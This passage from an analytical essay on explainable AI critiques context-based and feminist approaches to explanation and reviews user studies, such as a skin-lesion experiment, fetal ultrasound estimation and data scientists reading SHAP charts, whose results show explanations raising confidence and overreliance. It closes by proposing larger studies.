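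The choice is also hard to justify by their own standards. Their table of methods recommends counterfactuals for operators such as clinicians, and SHAP for developers and validators, although they call these matches only starting points. SHAP scores also aren't guaranteed to give any information about how the predicted risk would change if the clinician raised the patient's sodium. The chart's one-sentence summary attributes the risk to the emergency visit, low sodium and "multiple prior readmissions", replacing blood pressure with a factor that isn't among the chart's top three.

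Dhar and colleagues also criticise their own example for leaving out the patient, and point out that prior hospital stays may reflect poverty. They want hospitals to document each method's limits, let clinicians report misleading explanations, and keep records of how explanations affect decisions. They warn that participation can become a token gesture. But none of these reflections changes the chart, and a team can go through all three questions, note the ethical problems and still build what it would have built anyway.

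Planning for each context also makes methods harder to compare, as Hancox-Li and Kumar concede. If every hospital and lender has its own explanation and its own idea of success, it is hard to tell which methods work. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, offers a way to keep the context and still measure how well an explanation works. It treats each use of an explanation as a decision under uncertainty, with a rule that scores each action once the truth is known.

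For example, a rejected applicant has to decide whether to put effort into a change that might get her the loan. Suppose she values the loan at 10 and the effort at 4, and half of such changes work. If she acts, she gains 6 when the change works and loses 4 when it doesn't. If she does nothing, she gains 0. Without an explanation, she does best by always acting, for an average gain of 1. If she always knew whether the change would work, she would act only when it did, for an average gain of 3. An explanation can therefore add at most 2, and researchers can compare methods by how much of this gain they provide. The result depends on the values 10 and 4, which applicants are better placed to supply than the lender.

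### Explanations that are not in the model

These proposals are compatible with the usual assumption that an explanation describes something already present in the model. Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*, reject that assumption. They follow Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist philosopher who drew on Haraway and quantum physics. When physicists send particles through two narrow slits, a striped pattern builds up on the screen behind, but it disappears if they measure which slit each particle goes through. The physicist Niels Bohr concluded that what we observe depends on the measuring apparatus. Barad extends this idea to knowledge in general and holds that observer, instrument and object have no fixed boundaries between them until observation draws some.

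Applied to AI, this means that an explanation arises between a model, a tool, a person and a setting. Morreale and colleagues contrast this with two more common views. On one, an explanation tool is like a lens that shows the model's reasons exactly. On the other, it is like a mirror that distorts them. Both views assume that the reasons are there to be found. Morreale and colleagues write their own view as

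δᵢ = D(M, Aᵢ, Hᵢ, Cᵢ)

where M is the model, Aᵢ the tool, Hᵢ the person, Cᵢ the context and δᵢ the result of that combination. A user compares several such results and forms an explanation from where they agree and differ, and this also changes the user. The notation summarises the position but doesn't specify how to calculate D.

Morreale and colleagues give the example of an attribution graph in which Ameisen and colleagues grouped several units of a language model under the label "Michael Jordan". Some of those units responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to Jordan. Morreale and colleagues conclude that researchers impose such meanings on a model rather than find them there.

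They illustrate the alternative with an imaginary interface for a model that generates music from text. It has three users:

- A developer wants to know what the model has learned about "sacred" music. She asks for a string quartet for a sacred ceremony, then changes "sacred" to "religious" or removes songs from one region from the training data. Several people describe how the music changes. They might find that organs and choirs appear only when the data include that region, which would suggest that the model has a narrow idea of the sacred.
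- A lawyer wants to know which training song contributed most to a generated one. He tries different attribution methods and subsets of the data, listens to the candidates, and returns to earlier results as new ones come in.
- A musician trains several small classifiers, called probes, to detect musical concepts inside the model. The interface looks for passages where they disagree, such as a string part that one probe labels as melody and another as accompaniment. The musician may respond by redefining the concepts.

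Morreale and colleagues say that their framework is mainly conceptual and that they haven't tested these designs. The musician's case is the most convincing, because whether a string part is melody or accompaniment can depend on how someone listens. The other two cases rely on facts about the model. Whether organs disappear when the developer removes a region's songs doesn't depend on who is listening. The lawyer has to define "greatest contribution", but once he has chosen a definition, a method can give a wrong answer.

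The same is true of many claims in explainable AI. The experiment that switched Claude's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" could have failed. Even the criticism of the "Michael Jordan" label depends on a measurement that anyone with access to the model can repeat. Morreale and colleagues could reply that somebody still had to choose what to measure. That is true, but people's purposes can determine which question they ask without determining the answer. Hancox-Li and Kumar would agree that somebody has to choose, but they also hold that some views are "less false" than others.

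Morreale and colleagues choose between explanations by giving more credit to those that different methods repeatedly agree on. But a direct test of the model is better evidence than agreement, since similar methods can share mistakes.

They also argue that whoever decides what an explanation shows is responsible for what it leaves out. But an applicant who wants to hold the lender responsible needs more than this. If she says the formula deducts 10 points from women, the lender shouldn't be able to answer that this is one interpretation among several.

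## What do studies of users show?

Researchers would have to test a seamful chart or a conversation with a model on people to learn whether it helps, but those who develop explanation methods seldom run such tests.

### How few methods researchers test

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the academic database Scopus for a decade of papers on explainable AI. They counted papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". The search returned 18,254 papers. To find those that involved people, they searched the same titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" and "user interview", which left 253. They read these and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested the explanation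 method on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

The true share is probably higher, because the list of phrases omits "user study" and misses abstracts that mention only participants or clinicians. It would miss *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for example, although the abstract describes experiments with 776 people. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) used a broader definition and found 206 user studies published by July 2022. Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold error would bring their figure to only 7%. But they also cite Nauta and others, who surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five evaluated its method with users. Even on that estimate, most papers offer no evidence that anybody understands the explanations.

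Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, many recruited students to stand in for professionals, and several relied on two or three experts. Many simply asked people whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative.

### Who takes part

Peters and Carman checked where the participants in the 206 studies they reviewed came from. Ninety-nine studies didn't report this. Of the 107 that did, 87 recruited only in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, most often the United States. Yet 75 of the 107 drew conclusions about "users", "people" or "humans" in general, and 63 of those 75 had only Western participants.

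This matters if people in different societies want different explanations. Psychologists have found that Americans tend to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs and character, while people in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often mention roles, norms and economic circumstances. Peters and Carman suggest that many people may therefore want explanations of AI that refer to its social setting. Only seven of the 206 studies tested explanations that mentioned social rules, contexts or functions, and none compared reactions to these explanations with reactions to explanations of the model's internal factors.

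Peters and Carman extrapolate the suggestion from how people explain each other's behavior, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested it on AI. Their sample wordings would not test it very well. One, for example, replaces a claim about what a program "knows" with a statement of the program's task, so the reader learns nothing about society. In lending, a better test would compare a list of features with an explanation of why women in the applicant's position tend to have lower incomes.

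### Early studies of data scientists

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether explanation tools help data scientists find faults. They altered American census data and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, so that predicted income jumped at that age. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored a model, five using SHAP and six using the built-in charts of an additive model.

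Only four of the eleven questioned the jump at 38, and only one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three names. On average, they identified 2.5 of the six issues the researchers had in mind but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

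Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least important features appeared most important. Compared with those who saw the real charts, these participants had less confidence in the model, but they were about as confident that the explanation was reasonable and about as willing to deploy the model. About two thirds of all participants rated the model ready for deployment, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. SHAP users answered factual questions about their charts less accurately than users of the additive model, but the two tools explained different models, so the charts may not account for the whole difference.

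Hancox-Li and Kumar contrast this result with a study that found that SHAP's explanations fit human intuition well, and take the contrast as a sign that usefulness depends on the purpose. But the two findings may have a common cause, because an explanation that fits people's intuitions gives them little reason to look for a fault.

They also recommended interactive displays such as Gamut. In *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) watched 12 data scientists use the tool for about an hour and a half each while thinking aloud. The participants could compare two houses, or change a feature and see how the predicted price changed. Interaction became their main way of exploring the model, and they could not imagine doing without it. They were also eager to rationalise whatever the display showed. Since nobody used a static version, the study can't show that interaction improved anyone's judgement.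 A later experiment on image classification gives a reason for caution, summarised in its title: *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve human-AI team's classification accuracy* (2024).

These studies are old for this field, and their participants were people who build models. More recent experiments have involved doctors and members of the public.

### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

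Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Everyone judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI model that was right about ten and wrong about two. Chance determined which of four displays each person saw:

- the prediction and the model's confidence in it, with no explanation
- the prediction with a heat map, which scores regions of the image as a feature-importance method does
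- the prediction with similar photographs that had the same label
- the prediction with a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model from 2023

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's accuracy without AI:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
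| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The heat map made almost no difference. The written explanation made people follow the model more, whether the model was right or wrong. It added 4.8 points to the benefit of a right prediction and 6.5 points to the harm of a wrong one, and the added harm was statistically significant. The explanation's overall advantage was not statistically significant, and it depends on how good the model is. If these effects stayed the same for a worse model, the explanation would do more harm than good once the model was right less than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3).

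GPT-4V wrote a justification for whatever diagnosis a separate model had made. When that model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation was that the two halves of the mole didn't match, which is a real warning sign for melanoma. People without training found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, according to Zewe's MIT News report on the experiments, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

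These people accepted bad advice from the AI, but they also ignored good advice. With its help they were right about 76% of the photographs on average, whereas following it every time would have made them right about 83%. No display reliably helped them tell good advice from bad.

The 153 primary care doctors in the other experiment had the harder task of naming up to three possible skin diseases from a photograph. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them, and medical students doing the same task did defer to the AI more often. But the doctors were so rarely right without AI that they had little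 accuracy to lose, so the experiment is a weak test of whether bad advice can mislead them.

Timing also seemed to matter. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and others saw it first. Among doctors who received written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first led to a 19-point increase in the share who were right only when the AI was right. Average final accuracy was about the same in either order.

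### Differences between people in the same job

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten British clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each worked through 65 images without AI, then 65 with a model's prediction, then 65 with a prediction and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image with parts of training images, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like one they have seen before. It did not list feature scores.

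| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The prediction greatly improved accuracy. Explanations came with a further small improvement, but this could be due to chance or practice, because the explanations always came last. Confidence rose by a small but statistically significant amount. Nicolson and colleagues had expected explanations to increase trust in the model and reliance on it, but found no significant change in either. They also counted how often each clinician relied on the model when its estimate was better than theirs and ignored it when it was worse. This rose from 66% to 69%, which could also be due to chance.

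Individual clinicians differed widely from the averages. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without them. Those who said the explanations helped did tend to improve, but the researchers found no prior characteristic, such as age, experience or opinions about AI, that predicted who would benefit.

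The study had ten participants, so it could have missed all but the strongest predictors. Even so, nine of the ten had the same job and reacted in opposite ways, which is a problem for proposals that match explanations to roles. Dhar and colleagues, for example, recommend one set of methods for doctors and another for engineers.

Other studies have had better results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, identifies 11 of 57 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one, the researchers varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct, and clinicians who were given explanations did better overall at accepting correct ones and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also lists this experiment among three that found overreliance or a related bias, so an explanation can improve average performance and still make some errors more likely.

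### Trust and satisfaction

Many evaluations measure only what people think of an explanation. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read heartbeat reports that combined SHAP scores with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine would have been comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. All 12 saw the same reports and had no others to compare them to. In the skin experiment, people without medical training also found the written explanations convincing, including the ones that misled them.

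*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) gives stronger evidence about acceptance, from 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood before operations. They made decisions about invented patients before and after seeing a recommendation, which came alone, with SHAP scores, or with SHAP scores and an explanation in clinical terms. They accepted the recommendation most when it came with the clinical explanation, and acceptance correlated with trust, satisfaction and usability.

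This supports writing explanations in a profession's own language, if the aim is to get people to use the system. But the clinical version also contained more information than the others, so its wording may not be the only reason it did better. Higher acceptance could also mean either better judgement or more overreliance, and researchers can't tell which unless they know when the advice is wrong.

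Interviews suggest that one explanation format will not satisfy everyone. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), cardiovascular professionals liked SHAP more than counterfactuals or anchors, but no single format met all their needs. They preferred a layered display, with SHAP for a quick look and counterfactuals for difficult cases. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, clinicians also differed in when they wanted an explanation at all. These preferences are a reason to offer a choice, but they don't show that people decide better with the display they prefer.

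### Do affected people notice more?

These experiments don't test the most distinctive feminist claims. None of them gives the same explanations to developers and to people whom a model has harmed, and counts the faults each group finds. They also don't compare an explanation that affected people helped design with one that specialists designed alone, or follow a participatory project to see whether the organisation changed its decisions.

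A study of a hospital scheduling system comes closest, because the explanations were shown to the nurses whose schedules the system set. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their schedules after an hour of training. Nurses who used the explanations more tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46), and nurses commented that the explanations helped reduce conflict. But satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at the explanations. The researchers did not check whether the nurses read the scores correctly or whether anyone used them to find an unfair schedule.

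Researchers also lack a standard way to measure some of the feminist proposals' goals. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that no existing metric measures whether all groups can understand explanations and act on them. A lender could give men and women equally accurate explanations and still not know whether both could use them.

The skin experiments do contain evidence about a disadvantaged group, but it concerns the model rather than its explanations. For patients with dark skin, improving the model may matter more than improving the explanation. Untrained people were 3.3 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin without AI, and 1.7 points less accurate with it. Xu and colleagues had trained the model to perform about equally well on both. They cite an earlier experiment by Groh and others in which a good model narrowed the same kind of gap among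 doctors, while a model that was right only 47% of the time widened it.

### What a decisive study would compare

Xu and colleagues reject a one-size-fits-all approach to explanation in medicine, and their results give that view some support. The written explanation had the largest effect on untrained people, both helpful and harmful, and seemed to help doctors least. The best display for doctors may have been the one with no explanation. But these results support a different kind of tailoring from the one Hancox-Li and Kumar propose. Researchers, not patients, chose all four displays, and the easiest one to read did the most harm when the model was wrong.

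To test the standpoint claim, researchers could build a set of lending models, some sound and some with known faults, such as a deduction for women or an outdated limit on the number of loans. People whom lenders had refused, developers and randomly recruited testers would see the same explanations and flag the models they thought were faulty. Each group's score would be

share of faulty models flagged − share of sound models flagged

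so that a group that flags everything scores zero. Half of each group would first read a short briefing on how lending can discriminate. If developers with the briefing did as well as the refused applicants, the concepts would be enough. If the applicants still did better, their experience would be contributing something that the briefing left out.

Such a study would have to be much larger than most. If half the developers and 65% of the applicants would notice a particular fault, researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

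A separate study would be needed to test whether participation improves explanations. Researchers could ask teams of specialists to design explanations, with refused applicants as paid members of some teams but not others. All teams would have the same budget, time and background reading. Other applicants would then receive the decision alone, a standard SHAP chart or one of the teams' explanations. The researchers would record whether these applicants chose a change that would get them the loan and whether they contested the decisions that deserved it, and would report trust and satisfaction separately. They would need many teams of each kind, because with only one of each, a better explanation might reflect a better designer. Some months later, they would also need to check whether the lender had corrected any of the faults that applicants found.
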